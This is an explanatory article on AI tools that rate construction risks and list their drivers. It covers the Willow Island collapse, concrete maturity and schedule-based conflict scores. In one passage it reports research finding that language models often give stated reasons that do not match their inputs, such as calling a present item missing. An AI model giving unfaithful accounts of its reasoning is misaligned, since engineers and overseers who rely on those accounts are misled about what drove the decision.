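# AI Risk Ratings with Stated Reasons in Safety-Critical Engineering

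## What a stated reason for a risk rating is, and what an engineer does with it

Engineers on building sites, in power plants and on bridges increasingly work with software that rates the risk of activities and components. A *risk rating* is a score or a level, such as "high", that the software gives to one activity or component. A rating high enough to be shown to an engineer is a *flag*. Some tools also state the factors behind a rating, such as uncured concrete, an overdue inspection or two crews in the same place. Each stated factor is a *driver*. In *Integrating Evidence into the Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Love, Matthews and colleagues (2024) name Autodesk's Construction IQ, Kwant.ai and Trackunit IrisX as decision-support software that construction firms can buy off the shelf. They also complain that many AI systems built for the industry give recommendations without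 explaining how they reached them.

Take an invented case. A crew poured a floor slab at noon on Wednesday, and at eight on Thursday morning another crew is due to stack pallets of blocks on it. At six the site engineer opens the planning tool and finds the loading rated "high", with three drivers:

- Concrete 20 hours old at loading, in cold weather
- Last inspection of the temporary supports: nine days ago
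- Crane lifts above a crew during the loading

Each line of the stated reason rests on an *assumption*, something that must be true of the site, the records or the model for the driver to support the rating. The engineer has two hours to find and check these assumptions.

### Checking the slab flag line by line

The reason given for the concrete's rating assumes that age and weather are a fair guide to strength, and they may not be. The tool may have taken the air temperature from a district forecast while the contractor kept the slab covered and heated all night, or the mix may be one that hardens fast. The engineer looks for a temperature record from the slab itself and any strength test, and asks how much the pallets weigh. Working out strength from time and temperature is a separate calculation, and it was central to the Willow Island collapse of 1978. The tool's rating, high or low,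 cannot establish whether the slab can carry the pallets. A "low" would also not have satisfied OSHA's *Subpart Q—Concrete and Masonry Construction* (2012), in which the US workplace-safety regulator forbids construction loads on a concrete structure until the employer determines, on information from someone qualified in structural design, that it can carry them.

The date on the inspection line is odd because the pour was yesterday, and OSHA's *Requirements for cast-in-place concrete* requires the employer to inspect the shores, the props that hold up a fresh slab, immediately before, during and immediately after a pour. Either somebody skipped the checks or the record never reached the system that feeds the tool. If the checks were skipped, the engineer inspects the props now. If the inspection sheets are in the site office, the engineer corrects the record and runs the rating again. A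 British engineer might also ask for a formal "permit to load". HSE's *The management of temporary works in the construction industry*, guidance from the UK regulator, calls for one where necessary, along with a check of the supports against their design.

The line about the crane assumes that people will be where the schedule puts them, which the engineer can check by calling the lift supervisor. Their jobs matter too, because while a load hangs still, OSHA's *Keeping clear of the load* (2010) bars workers from the area where it could fall unless they are hooking, guiding or attaching it, or operating a concrete bucket. It also requires hoisting routes that keep exposure low, where such routes exist, so the crane may be able to swing round the other side. But this line concerns a dropped load, while the other two concern a slab that gives way, and the tool has combined both hazards in a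 one-word rating. Moving the crew removes the dropped-load hazard but does not change the slab.

After these checks, the engineer can accept the rating and postpone the loading, correct an input, or override the rating. An *override* is an engineer's decision against the rating, either to dismiss a flag or to stop work that the tool rated low-risk. The second kind is easy to forget because no flag prompts it.

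If the tool had shown only "high", the engineer could obey the rating, ignore it, or spend the two hours available on a general inspection with no hint of where to start. An engineer who happened to know that the pallets weigh twice what the plan assumed also couldn't tell whether the rating already included the extra weight. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) describes the same problem in American courts. COMPAS, a proprietary score for the risk that a defendant will be arrested again, leaves out the seriousness of the current crime. Judges have to factor that in themselves, and Rudin suspects that many do not know they have to.

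A bare score also invites *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without checking it. Love and colleagues describe users who trust the tool too much and discount their own expertise and site knowledge, and they note that production pressure leaves site staff little time to reason about an output. Drivers give the engineer something to check. Experiments can test whether people do check them or just find the advice more convincing.

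### Four ways to produce drivers

The simplest source is an explicit rule or formula. The slab tool might, for example, add 40 points for concrete under 24 hours old in cold weather, 30 for an inspection more than a week old and 20 for a lift above a crew, and print "high" from 65 upwards. The slab would score 90. Moving the crew would lower the score to 70, which is still "high". Finding the missing inspection sheets instead would lower it to 60 and remove the flag, although the concrete would be just as young. The main advantage of a formula is that an engineer who can read it can see this and object. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a review, reports that construction has used rule-based expert systems for decades. Their weakness is that covering more situations takes more rules, and at some point nobody can follow them.

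In an *interpretable model*, an algorithm learns the thresholds and weights from past cases, but the result is simple enough for a person to follow from inputs to rating. It might be a small decision tree or a short list of if-then rules. Rudin's example is a three-rule model that uses only age and number of past crimes and predicts rearrest as accurately as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 inputs. According to the 2022 construction review, opaque models generally predict better, but Rudin argues that the gap often vanishes when the data are structured and the inputs meaningful. Concrete age and days since inspection are such inputs, so Rudin's argument is the stronger one for a flag like the slab's. It is weaker for a tool that works from site photographs. The label "interpretable" also needs checking. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gives the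 example of attention mechanisms, components of language-processing networks that researchers considered readable by design until later work cast doubt on this.

When the model is too complicated to follow, a second procedure can produce the drivers after the prediction is made. It gives each input an *attribution*, a number for how much that input contributed to the prediction. One common method, LIME, runs the model on many slightly altered copies of the case and fits a simple linear formula to the results; the formula's weights become the drivers. Another, SHAP, uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit. Love and colleagues give a made-up project with an 87% predicted risk of delay, where weather contributes +0.25, frequent change orders +0.22, slow material supply +0.18 and the manager's experience −0.08. LIME's numbers can shift with the way it alters the copies,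 and it can miss an important input altogether. Rudin's objection is more basic: a second model can reproduce a black box's predictions from different inputs. It could explain a rearrest score by race when the score used only age and criminal record, because race is correlated with both in the data. On a site, it could similarly give "January" as a driver when the model used temperature.

Finally, a language model can write the reasons as sentences. These are the easiest reasons to read, but their link to the rating is the hardest to establish. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, had small open models choose between candidates described in short profiles and say what a rejected one lacked. In about 32% of the specific complaints, the profile did contain the item that the model had called missing. Adding an item that really was missing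 shifted the choice more than adding an irrelevant sentence did in one of three set-ups, with no detectable difference in the other two. Other results are more favourable. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), models' explanations of themselves helped other models predict their behaviour, and for the best performers corrected roughly a third of the wrong predictions. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) associates each doubling of model size with a gain of 12 percentage points in faithfulness, though *A Positive Case* found no steady gain beyond a modest level of capability. The sentences therefore carry some information about the model, but an engineer cannot tell how much from reading them. The kind of error Rastogi counted is easier to catch. For example, if a stated reason is "no inspection on record", the engineer can check the record.

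### Four questions for any list of drivers

**Did the tool use the stated factor?** A list of stated factors is *faithful* if it matches what the tool used to reach its rating. Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish this from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. They argue that people cannot judge faithfulness just by looking at an explanation, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. Testing faithfulness therefore requires running the tool again, for example with a different inspection date, to see whether the rating changes. Even then, faithfulness is usually a matter of degree, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still treats measuring it as an open problem, since different tests can give different results.

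**Is the factor true on site?** The engineer has to answer this, and the answer can differ from the answer about faithfulness. Suppose the slab tool did use the nine-day gap, but the inspector walked the props on Wednesday evening without logging it. The driver is then faithful but false. A language model might also write, correctly, that the inspection is overdue when the inspection log played no part in the rating. This matters because another inspection may lapse next week and the rating may stay "low", which an engineer who believes the tool uses inspection dates will take as reassurance.

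A list of reasons is *complete* if it omits no factor important to the real risk. (The 2022 construction review uses "complete" for an explanation that lets people anticipate the model's behaviour.) Suppose the props stand on timber pads on frozen ground that is thawing. OSHA requires those pads to be sound, rigid and able to carry the load, but a tool without ground data will never list them as a driver. All three drivers it does list could be faithful and true, and the slab could still come down because the pads shifted. Improving the explanation would not fix this, because the tool has no data on the ground.

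**Can the engineer check it before the decision is due?** A driver is *checkable* if the engineer can confirm or refute it with the time and access available. A laboratory result that arrives on Friday can't inform a decision due at six on Thursday. Wording also affects whether a driver is checkable. Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo (2026), in *Explainable AI*, warn that an explanation can be mathematically faithful and still use variables that engineers cannot connect to anything they know. For example, "Component 7 of the compressed sensor data is elevated" might describe the model perfectly, but an engineer can't go and inspect component 7.

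### A driver is not yet a cause

A driver can pass all four tests without being a cause of failure. Cold, young concrete is weak because the reaction that hardens it runs slowly at low temperature, and that weakness could bring the slab down. An overdue inspection doesn't loosen any props, but it means that a loose one could go unnoticed. It may also be a sign of a badly run site where other things are wrong. It can therefore predict collapse quite well and belongs on the list, but it calls for a different response. Someone who signs the inspection sheet without looking at the props will lower the rating without reducing the risk.

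This matters most when a tool suggests remedies. Love and colleagues imagine a high-rise site with a 72% predicted chance of a serious incident. The tool calculates that the figure would fall to 28% if inexperienced workers made up less than 20% of the crew instead of 40%, and if scaffolds were inspected twice a week instead of once. The 28% is the model's prediction for a site with those characteristics, and the real risk might not fall that far if this site made the changes. In past records, the sites with two inspections a week may also have had steadier crews and better managers, which a site doesn't gain by adding an inspection. Elsewhere in the same paper, Love and colleagues set a stricter standard, which this example needs to meet, that a causal claim requires both a correlation and a mechanism linking the two things. They cite AI systems that seemed to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays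 but relied on features unrelated to the disease, and failed in new hospitals. Vinuesa and colleagues test a causal claim by asking whether the relationship holds when somebody deliberately changes the factor.

### Who needs which evidence

A flag has other readers besides the site engineer. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (2025) takes five groups from IEEE P7001, a standard on transparency: end users, bystanders and the wider public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers with their expert witnesses. Love and colleagues observe that developers want to know how the model performs and how it works inside, while site staff need reasons in familiar terms that are relevant to their immediate work. For the slab, the engineer wants this morning's temperature reading, the developer wants to know which temperature the tool received as input, and an investigator would want both as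 they stood at six o'clock, along with the name of whoever decided. The groups also overlap, since the engineer who dismisses the flag on Thursday may be a witness a year later.

Love and colleagues also sketch a ranking of evidence for construction. Live sensor data come first, followed by records of past performance, expert judgement, project documents and contracts, and finally the views of subcontractors, clients and neighbours. The order is reasonable for deciding how much weight a prediction deserves, but it would mislead an engineer deciding whether to remove the slab's shores on Thursday morning. Their example of a project document, fourth of the five, is a specification that sets the required curing time, which may matter more to that decision than anything ranked above it. OSHA lets an employer remove the shores either on a proper strength test or because the site has met the conditions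 in the plans and specifications. A record of a hundred earlier slabs that survived early removal is evidence about risk, but it satisfies neither condition. Love and colleagues acknowledge that their ranking comes from a literature review and not from trials with users.

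## Curing time: the Willow Island cooling tower, 1978

On 27 April 1978, crews at Willow Island, West Virginia, were building the second of two concrete cooling towers for a power station. Their scaffolding hung from the top ring of the tower wall, a ring they had poured the day before. Every earlier ring had held, but shortly after 10 a.m. this one gave way, and all 51 workers on the scaffold fell to their deaths.

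The National Bureau of Standards, a federal laboratory, investigated the failure for OSHA. Lew, Fattal and colleagues (1979) concluded in *Investigation of Construction Failure of Reinforced Concrete Cooling Tower at Willow Island* that the most probable cause was construction load on concrete that was not yet strong enough to carry it.

### One lift a day

Crews built the tower in rings five feet high, called lifts. The formwork and scaffold hung from vertical beams bolted through the wall at 96 points around the tower, so the wall carried all their weight. Each morning, hydraulic jacks raised the whole assembly onto the previous day's concrete. Above the tenth lift, the assembly also carried six small cranes, called catheads, which hoisted the concrete.

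Lew and colleagues took the daily timetable from interviews with workers. Carpenters arrived at about 6:30 a.m. and loosened the forms from the last lift, while labourers unbolted the lowest beams. Jacking started at about 8:30. The first bucket of concrete went up at about 10, and pouring went on until 2 or 3 p.m. The new lift then had the night to harden. The forensic engineer Sean Brady, writing for Engineers Ireland, says the contractor, Research-Cottrell, had already built 36 towers with this system.

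On the 27th, the assembly was hanging mostly from lift 28, and the crews had placed about a cubic yard of lift 29. A bucket was rising to cathead no. 4 when workers on the ground heard a loud crack from that direction. The cathead tilted slowly inwards, and lift 28 peeled off the tower in both directions from there. The investigators tested the hoist cable, the anchor bolts and other parts from the wreckage, and found none that had failed first.

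When the collapse began, about 18 hours had passed since the crews finished pouring lift 28. They had finished the part at cathead no. 4 earlier, so the concrete there was about 20 hours old. The collapse began there, in some of the oldest concrete in the ring, because that part carried the hoisting load.

Two test cylinders of lift 28's concrete, kept at the foot of the tower, broke at 283 pounds per square inch (psi) after 24 hours and at 299 psi after 25. The 1982 edition of the same report, published by the National Bureau of Standards, explains how the investigators estimated the strength at 20 hours. They assumed the concrete had no strength until it set at six hours and drew a straight line from that point to the test results, which gives 14/18 of 283, or 220 psi (1.5 MPa). The true figure may have been nearer 200 psi, since the wall was at a different temperature from the cylinders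 and water rises to the top of a fresh pour.

Lew and Fattal (1980) calculated in *Analysis of Construction Conditions Affecting the Structural Response of the Cooling Tower* that the wall would start to crush near cathead no. 4 if the concrete's strength was 1,000 psi or less. The concrete in lift 28 had about a fifth of that strength. A safety factor of 2.0 required 4,000 psi. Doubling the safety factor takes four times the concrete strength because the steel bars limit the wall's resistance to bending more than the concrete does.

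Brady blames the cold. The temperature at the site that night is uncertain because the investigators used readings from an airport five miles away and about 170 feet above the river. But Halvorsen and Farahmandnia (1985), in *The Willow Island Collapse*, compared the autumn and spring phases of the work and found that the weather gave the concrete similar potential to gain strength. The crews built faster in spring, so each lift took its load sooner. The cement may also have contributed. Samples that investigators collected from the supplier after the collapse fell short of the standard for that type of cement in both chemical composition and seven-day strength. The faster pace looks like the strongest of these explanations, since the autumn lifts went through much the same weather and held.

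### The dispute over the bolts

The contractor's consultants, Lev Zetlin Associates, rejected the official finding. According to Brady, they argued that workers had removed critical anchor bolts that carried load down into lift 27, and that the failure would have been unlikely with those bolts in place.

Both sides agreed that the bolts were missing. Lew and colleagues had themselves found that the bottom row in lift 27 was gone, with no torn metal or broken fragments to suggest that the bolts had snapped. The two sides disagreed about what the bolts would have done. When Lew and Fattal added the missing bolts to a computer model of the beams and the wall, the sideways forces at the two bolts in lift 28 fell by about 10 and 22 percent, but the stresses at the critical points were still well beyond what the wall could take. This isn't an independent check, because Lew and Fattal were defending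 their own earlier conclusion. Still, the reduction is small given that the concrete had a fifth of the strength it needed.

The same analysis also complicates the official story. A cable called the static line ran from each cathead to the ground and guided the buckets as they rose. On 17 April the crews had moved its lower anchor to a point near the centre of the tower, which increased the load on the wall. Lew and Fattal calculated that with the anchor in its old position, lift 28 would probably have held even at 220 psi, although one point in the wall would have been close to its limit.

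After the anchor moved, lift 26 had five days to harden before the next pour, and lift 27 had two. Lift 28 was the first to have less than one, so the morning of the collapse was the first time the new anchor position coincided with concrete less than a day old. A list of drivers that included "concrete 20 hours old" but didn't mention the anchor would have been true, but it would have left out a factor without which the tower would probably have stood.

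### From age to maturity

Age is a poor driver even where the loads never change, because it ignores temperature. Engineers correct for this with the *maturity method*, which Carino and Lew's *The Maturity Method* describes as a way to account for the combined effects of time and temperature on strength. Lew also led the Willow Island analysis. The engineering firm WJE investigated the collapse too, and ran maturity tests to recreate the conditions. Its *Willow Island Cooling Tower Collapse Investigation* describes the accident as a turning point in how engineers specify and measure early strength.

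The simplest version is the Nurse–Saul formula:

M = Σ (T − T0) × Δt

Here T is the temperature of the concrete over a short interval, Δt is the length of the interval, and T0 is the *datum temperature*, below which the formula counts no hardening. The sum M is the maturity, in degree-hours. To convert M to a strength, the engineer needs a curve for that mix, which a laboratory draws by recording the temperature of samples as they cure and crushing them at several ages.

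Take concrete that stays at 4.4 °C all night and compare it with the same mix at 20 °C. (The 4.4 is an illustration and not a measurement from Willow Island.)

| | T0 = −10 °C | T0 = 0 °C |
|---|---|---|
| Maturity after 20 hours at 20 °C | 600 °C·h | 400 °C·h |
| Maturity after 20 hours at 4.4 °C | 288 °C·h | 88 °C·h |
| Hours at 4.4 °C needed to match the warm concrete | about 42 | about 91 |

A tool that gave only the age would treat the two as equal. A tool that used maturity would show a further wait of either 22 or 71 hours, depending on the datum setting, which may not appear on the screen. The lower datum gives cold concrete a higher maturity because it counts hours that the higher datum almost excludes.

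The right datum temperature depends on the cement. NRMCA's *CIP 39* (2021), a leaflet from the US ready-mixed concrete association, suggests 0 °C for ordinary Type I cement at temperatures between 0 and 40 °C. Willow Island used Type II cement with fly ash and a water-reducing additive, so that value may not apply there. The leaflet also describes the Arrhenius function, in which the hardening reaction speeds up exponentially with temperature. With the value it suggests for Type I cement, the cold concrete in the example needs about 53 hours. NRMCA considers this function the better description, but says that US state highway agencies more often use Nurse–Saul because the mathematics looks simpler. ASTM's standard for the method warns that accuracy depends in part on choosing the right datum temperature or its Arrhenius equivalent.

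A maturity figure is nearly impossible to check without its datum temperature. The National Bureau of Standards put lift 28's maturity at the time of the collapse at 43 °F-days. Spread over 20 hours, that is an average of about 52 °F above the datum. The concrete would have averaged about 66 °F if the datum was 14 °F (−10 °C), but 84 °F if it was 32 °F (0 °C). An engineer could object to the driver a tool gives for its rating only if it read something like "88 °C·h, datum 0 °C, curve for mix 12" instead of "cold concrete".

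The method also assumes that the concrete in the wall is the same mix that was used to produce the curve, so it cannot detect extra water in a batch or a change of cement. TDOT, Tennessee's transport department, checked maturity predictions in the field and found them accurate to within 10 percent for four of its concrete classes, but stresses that each curve applies to only one mix. The Willow Island investigators had two samples of cement from the same supplier, dated about five weeks apart. In mortar tests, one was 27 percent stronger than the other at three days, a difference that temperature readings would not have shown. Because of this limitation, NRMCA repeats ASTM's advice to run additional tests before safety-critical steps such as removing formwork.

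### The flag for that morning

Suppose a planning tool had held the site's pour dates, temperatures and crane layout, along with the strength that the wall needed. The decision was due by 8:30, when jacking would put the load on lift 28. Like the invented slab flag, this one would have mixed lines of very different value:

| Line of the flag | How to check it | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Lift 28 will be about 20 hours old at cathead no. 4 when hoisting starts | Read yesterday's pour record | Minutes |
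| Estimated strength about 200 psi; required strength 4,000 psi | Crush cylinders that cured beside the tower | Under an hour with a testing machine nearby, if someone cast the cylinders during the pour |
| Low maturity after a cool night | Read temperature sensors inside lift 28 and look up the strength on the curve for the mix | Immediate, if the crew embedded sensors and a laboratory drew the curve beforehand |
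| Static line anchored near the centre since 17 April; no lift this young has carried that load | Look at the anchor and compare the pour dates | Minutes to confirm; far longer for a structural engineer to recalculate the load |
| Bottom row of bolts absent from lift 27 | Look from the lower scaffold | Minutes |

The second line would have settled the matter. By the investigators' straight-line estimate, a cylinder tested at seven that morning would have broken at about 170 psi. NRMCA cautions that cylinders are a different size from the structure, so they warm and cool differently and can misrepresent its strength. This matters when the result is close to the requirement, but here the true strength could have been double the test result and still been too low.

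Both tests require preparation the day before. An engineer who sees the flag at 6:30 and finds no cylinders or sensors can't produce either by 8:30. Some tests work on the wall itself, such as measuring how far a probe penetrates or how much force pulls out an insert, but these also need equipment on site and a known relationship between their readings and the concrete's strength. If none of these tests is available, the engineer can't check the driver in the time left, and the sensible course is to hold the lift.

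The line about the bolts would have been the most tempting to act on, because it was true, anyone could confirm it by looking, and a labourer could fix the problem. Replacing the bolts would have removed the line from the screen, but the wall would still have failed, according to Lew and Fattal's calculation.

A short delay would not have helped much either. Many structural mixes take about 28 days to reach 4,000 psi, so the flag was really an objection to building one lift a day with this system. Moving the anchor back would probably have prevented the collapse on the 27th, but with very little margin. Fixing the problem properly required a slower schedule, a different mix or another way to carry the load, and a site engineer cannot arrange any of those at short notice.

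There was also nobody to receive such a flag. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) later used the accident as a lesson in safety culture, and its *Partial Collapse of the Willow Island Cooling Tower* (2011) quotes a state commission that found "no inspectors or supervisors of any kind on the job" responsible for deciding whether to proceed or give the concrete more time. A testing laboratory tested the concrete, but not necessarily before the forms came off, and apparently its contract gave it no authority to stop the work. OSHA cited the contractor for a wilful violation, alleging that it had failed to test field-cured specimens before removing the forms. According to the NRC, nobody had set a required strength for the supporting concrete either, and the contractor had never established how strong it was. The 4,000 psi figure in the table dates from 1980.

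### What the earlier lifts would have taught a model

Halvorsen and Farahmandnia found that more than half of the lifts placed that spring rested on concrete about as mature as lift 28. They add that several days of rain apparently delayed the work, and that the collapse might otherwise have happened sooner.

A model could learn risk from past outcomes, with one row of data per lift. On the morning of 27 April, every row would have recorded "no collapse", and more than half of the spring rows would also have recorded low maturity. The model would therefore have rated the practice as safe. Its stated reason might have been "many earlier lifts at similar maturity, no incidents". That reason would have been faithful to the model, true of the site, and easy to check against the site diary, but badly incomplete, because the rows recorded only whether the tower stood and not how close it came to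 falling.

Lew and colleagues found some physical evidence of that in lift 27, where the concrete was crushed around the bottom bolts at the ribs that had supported the catheads. They took it as a sign that large movements of the cathead legs had overworked those bolts during earlier stages of construction. An inspector who noticed such damage in time could have reported a near miss, even though a table of outcomes counts the days when it occurred as successes.

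Twenty-eight lifts without a collapse are weak evidence of safety, even if each lift carried the same independent chance of collapse. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, they are compatible with a chance as high as about one in ten per lift. Research-Cottrell's 36 earlier towers add little relevant evidence because their lifts had different concrete mixes, weather and crane positions. Including them, at roughly 80 lifts each, would add nearly 3,000 successes and lower the limit to about one in a thousand. This would raise the model's confidence without adding information about day-old concrete with the anchor near the centre, a combination that had not yet occurred on this tower.

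A calculated rating compares the strength of the concrete with the strength the load requires, so it doesn't need a collapse in its data. A strength of 220 psi against a required 1,000 is rated "high" on the first day of the job as much as on the last. The rating can still be wrong if its inputs are wrong. If nobody had updated the anchor position after 17 April, the calculation would have shown lift 28 just holding. An engineer would have caught the problem only if the tool required a proper safety factor or displayed the anchor position it had used.

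Machine learning is better used here to predict the concrete's strength, which a calculation can then compare with the load. Every crushed cylinder provides a strength measurement for training, so the training data doesn't depend on accidents. Temperature sensors on site can supply much of the input. The engineer should ask how large the model's errors are, in psi, for concrete in its first day. An average error of 300 psi is small for a model tested mostly on concrete at 4,000 psi, but it would have exceeded the entire strength of the concrete in lift 28. Two deliveries of nominally the same cement could also differ in strength by 27 percent at three days, so a model given only the recipe and the temperature will miss some of the variation that matters most unless someone also crushes a few cylinders from the current pour.

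## Overlapping operations: schedule models that score pairs of activities

On a crowded site, the danger often comes from a crew doing a different job, unlike at Willow Island, where the weak concrete was part of the same operation as the men standing on it. A roofer may know every hazard of roofing and still not know that a crane will swing concrete buckets over the roof at ten o'clock. The crane line on the invented slab flag was a driver of this kind. To produce it, a tool has to compare activities instead of rating each one alone.

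### Who is exposed, and when

In 2005, Sacks, Rozenfeld and Rosenfeld proposed in *Lean Scheduling for Safety* that planners use the construction schedule to forecast the risk to each work team. Planners could then avoid dangerous combinations of activities, and safety staff could concentrate on the days with the highest forecast risk. A 2009 paper, *Spatial and Temporal Exposure to Safety Hazards in Construction*, developed this idea into a set of algorithms called CHASTE ("construction hazard assessment with spatial and temporal exposure").

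CHASTE models an accident as a *loss-of-control event*, such as a dropped panel, that happens while someone is in a position to be hurt by it. Risk calculations for factories assume that the people who normally work at a spot are exposed. Builders move around, so CHASTE estimates their exposure separately. A knowledge base lists construction activities and the probability that each one leads to various loss-of-control events. CHASTE takes the times from the schedule and the places from a digital model of the building.

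Suppose, with invented numbers, that a formwork crew drops something over the edge once in 1,000 shifts, and that a plumber spends a tenth of each shift directly below. The chance that something falls while the plumber is underneath is one in 10,000 per shift. If the plumber works on the far side of the building that day, the chance is zero, even though the crew is just as likely to drop something.

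Other tools check the schedule against written rules, so the reason for a flag is the rule that applied. *Automated Scheduling Method for Reducing Spatial-Temporal Conflict Safety Risks* (Emamialeagha, Nazari and colleagues, 2025) reviews several. A system from 2010 searched a building model linked to the schedule for work at height and proposed safety measures. Another, from 2021, drew boxes around the crews' workspaces, calculated how much of each workspace overlapped with others, and assessed the overlaps using if-then rules from site engineers.

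Many such tools treat a crew as filling its whole workspace for the whole job, so two crews with a week's work on the same floor are flagged as clashing all week, even if they start at opposite ends and never meet. Engineers who see many such flags will probably start dismissing them. Commercial planning software can also find workspace clashes, but Emamialeagha and colleagues note that it doesn't rate their risk.

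### A formula for conflict

Rashidi Nasab, Malekitabar and colleagues (2023), in *Managing Safety Risks from Overlapping Construction Activities*, add another test: whether the hazard from one crew is of a kind that can hurt the other. Their score is a product:

conflict = source–target match × concurrency × spatial overlap

Concurrency is 1 if the two activities happen at the same time and 0 if they don't. Spatial overlap combines two more yes-or-no values, for whether the hazard reaches the other crew horizontally and whether it reaches their height. A zero in any factor makes the whole score zero, and the size of a nonzero score depends only on the source–target match.

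To build the match, Rashidi Nasab and colleagues read more than 300 accounts of accidents from OSHA, the US research institute NIOSH and published papers. The same themes were repeating after the first hundred. The researchers sorted the themes into 11 hazardous attributes, or ways an activity can endanger its neighbours (sparks, slippery surfaces, heavy objects at height), and nine susceptible attributes, or ways a crew can be open to harm (working near an edge, standing in the path of moving loads). A panel of experts rated from 0 to 5 how likely each hazard is to meet each susceptibility. The panel gave slippery surfaces a 5 with exposure to falls from height and a 0 with exposure to electric shock.

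Each activity also has a severity from 0 to 10 for every attribute. The full calculation for a hazardous activity and a susceptible one is

F = Σ (X × Y × P × T × E × H)

where X is the severity of the hazard, Y the severity of the susceptibility, P the panel's rating of the match, T concurrency, and E and H the vertical and horizontal exposure. The sum runs over all 99 combinations of attributes. One combination can contribute at most 10 × 10 × 5 = 500 points, so the maximum is 49,500. Rashidi Nasab and colleagues call P a probability, but it is a rating on a six-step scale. A score of 400 doesn't imply twice as many accidents as a score of 200.

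The method was tried on a sample project, a seven-storey concrete apartment building with four zones per floor and 12 types of activity. The software found 75 conflicts and rated six of them "catastrophic" and 22 "insignificant". Fixing reinforcement while another crew welded steel bars in the same zone had a risk level of 0.67 on a scale from 0 to 1. Putting the two crews in different zones lowered it only to 0.47.

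### Pouring columns near a roof crew

The paper works through one pair in detail: a crew pouring concrete columns in zone C while another crew installs the roof there. The largest single contribution comes from moving machinery, probably the crane buckets that carry the concrete, combined with roof workers who are in the path of heavy things being moved. Its score is 10 × 9 × 5 = 450. Adding up the points for each hazard gives the drivers that the tool could print:

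| Hazard from the column pour | Strongest match in the roof crew | Points for that match | All points from this hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machinery with moving parts | In the path of heavy things being moved | 450 | 2,124 |
| Heavy materials and equipment at height | Close to heavy materials; in the path of heavy things being moved (tied) | 300 | 1,280 |
| Heavy materials and equipment on site | Close to heavy materials | 400 | 880 |
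| Lack of space | Exposed to light and sparks | 400 | 880 |
| Slippery surfaces | Could fall from height | 240 | 840 |

The published total, including the smaller hazards, is 8,030. The score depends on direction, and the danger the roof crew poses to the crew pouring columns in the same zone is rated at only 3,898. The engineer can compare the scores to see which crew to protect first.

The list is faithful by construction, because each driver is part of the sum that produced the rating. If the contractor found a way to pour without the moving machinery, the score would fall by exactly 2,124 points. But a short list can still represent the score poorly. Printing the totals for each hazard is better, because the three highest single matches, at 450, 400 and 400, make up less than a sixth of the total, while the whole machinery row makes up more than a quarter.

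An open formula also lets a reader check the arithmetic, which an engineer who saw only the word "catastrophic" could not do. The individual cells in the published table add up to 8,090, not 8,030. The difference is a single 60 in the row for sharp materials, where every other cell is zero. It is probably a stray entry, and the error is harmless here.

The severity label deserves more suspicion than the summed score, because it only ranks pairs within one project. A score of 8,030 is 16 percent of the theoretical maximum, which would be "insignificant" on the paper's own scale. Rashidi Nasab and colleagues instead divide by the highest score in the project, 8,737, and get 92 percent, which falls in the band for a large number of fatalities. If the planner rescheduled every pair that scored above 4,620, a pair at 4,620 would go from "moderate" to "catastrophic", although nothing about that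 work had changed. The engineer should therefore ask to see the points as well as the label.

### What must be true for the score to hold

The tool uses the schedule to determine which activities overlap. If the pour slips from Tuesday to Thursday and nobody updates the plan, the tool flags an empty roof on Tuesday and scores Thursday's real overlap as zero. A quick call to the foreman would reveal the delay, but on Thursday no flag prompts anyone to call.

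Zones are lines on a planner's drawing, and a crane bucket on its way to zone C may cross zone B. The model has a setting for hazards that spread into other zones, but it works only if someone has set it correctly. The engineer can check that setting against the crane's actual route.

The table of attributes is the hardest assumption to check from the site. None of the 11 hazards covers an explosion, toxic gas or a support that gives way, so the tool could not have listed the weak concrete at Willow Island. Some of the panel's ratings are also strange. The published table gives a 0 to the match between an electric-shock hazard and workers exposed to electric shock, and to the match between sharp materials and workers exposed to sharp equipment. These may be printing errors. But if the software uses them, the electric-shock match adds nothing to the score even when a badly installed cable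 is beside an untrained crew, and the tool can never list that match as a driver.

Emamialeagha and colleagues point out that official accident reports usually cover severe incidents and leave out near misses. They also cite the criticism of attribute-based methods that the same attribute may have a different probability and severity in different trades. The 2023 model addresses part of this criticism because each activity has its own severities, but the match ratings are the same for everyone.

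Some of the drivers are hard to check even when the inputs are right. An engineer can watch where the crane bucket goes, but it is much less clear what to look for when the tool assigns 400 points to the pair "lack of space" and "exposed to light and sparks".

The formula also has no term for protective measures. Rashidi Nasab and colleagues suggest nets, barriers, safety training and close supervision, but a net under the columns leaves the score at 8,030 unless somebody lowers a severity by hand. An engineer who has seen the net in place may have a good reason to override the flag.

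The formula also omits the length of the overlap, so one hour scores the same as two weeks. Rashidi Nasab and colleagues leave duration to future research, and it is unclear whether a longer overlap raises or lowers the risk. If every hour carries the same small chance of an accident, say one in 10,000, then 40 hours carry a chance of about one in 250. But crews who share a floor for weeks may learn each other's routines and put up barriers, while a crane brought in for half an hour can catch people unprepared. If most of the danger is in the first hour, splitting one long overlap into several short ones could increase the risk.

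### Scores from filmed crews

The 2025 method of Emamialeagha and colleagues accounts for duration by adding up the score over every unit of time, so an overlap that lasts twice as long counts twice as much. It also replaces the boxes around workspaces with estimates of where people stand.

Emamialeagha and colleagues filmed pairs of workers building four block walls at a hospital site in Tehran, about 18 hours of work. They divided the floor in front of each wall into half-metre squares and counted how often a worker was in each square, using one frame every two seconds. A machine-learning model predicted these counts for walls of other lengths. For the crews who installed the steel posts between the walls, the researchers assumed that a worker was equally likely to be anywhere within 2.8 metres of the post.

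The score for two jobs done at the same time is the probability that the first crew's workers are in the shared area, multiplied by the probability that the second crew's workers are there. For example, building wall 84 while another crew installs post 2 scores about 0.52. Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if the crews move independently. But workers who see a scaffold coming will usually step aside, and workers who need the same tool may gather in one place.

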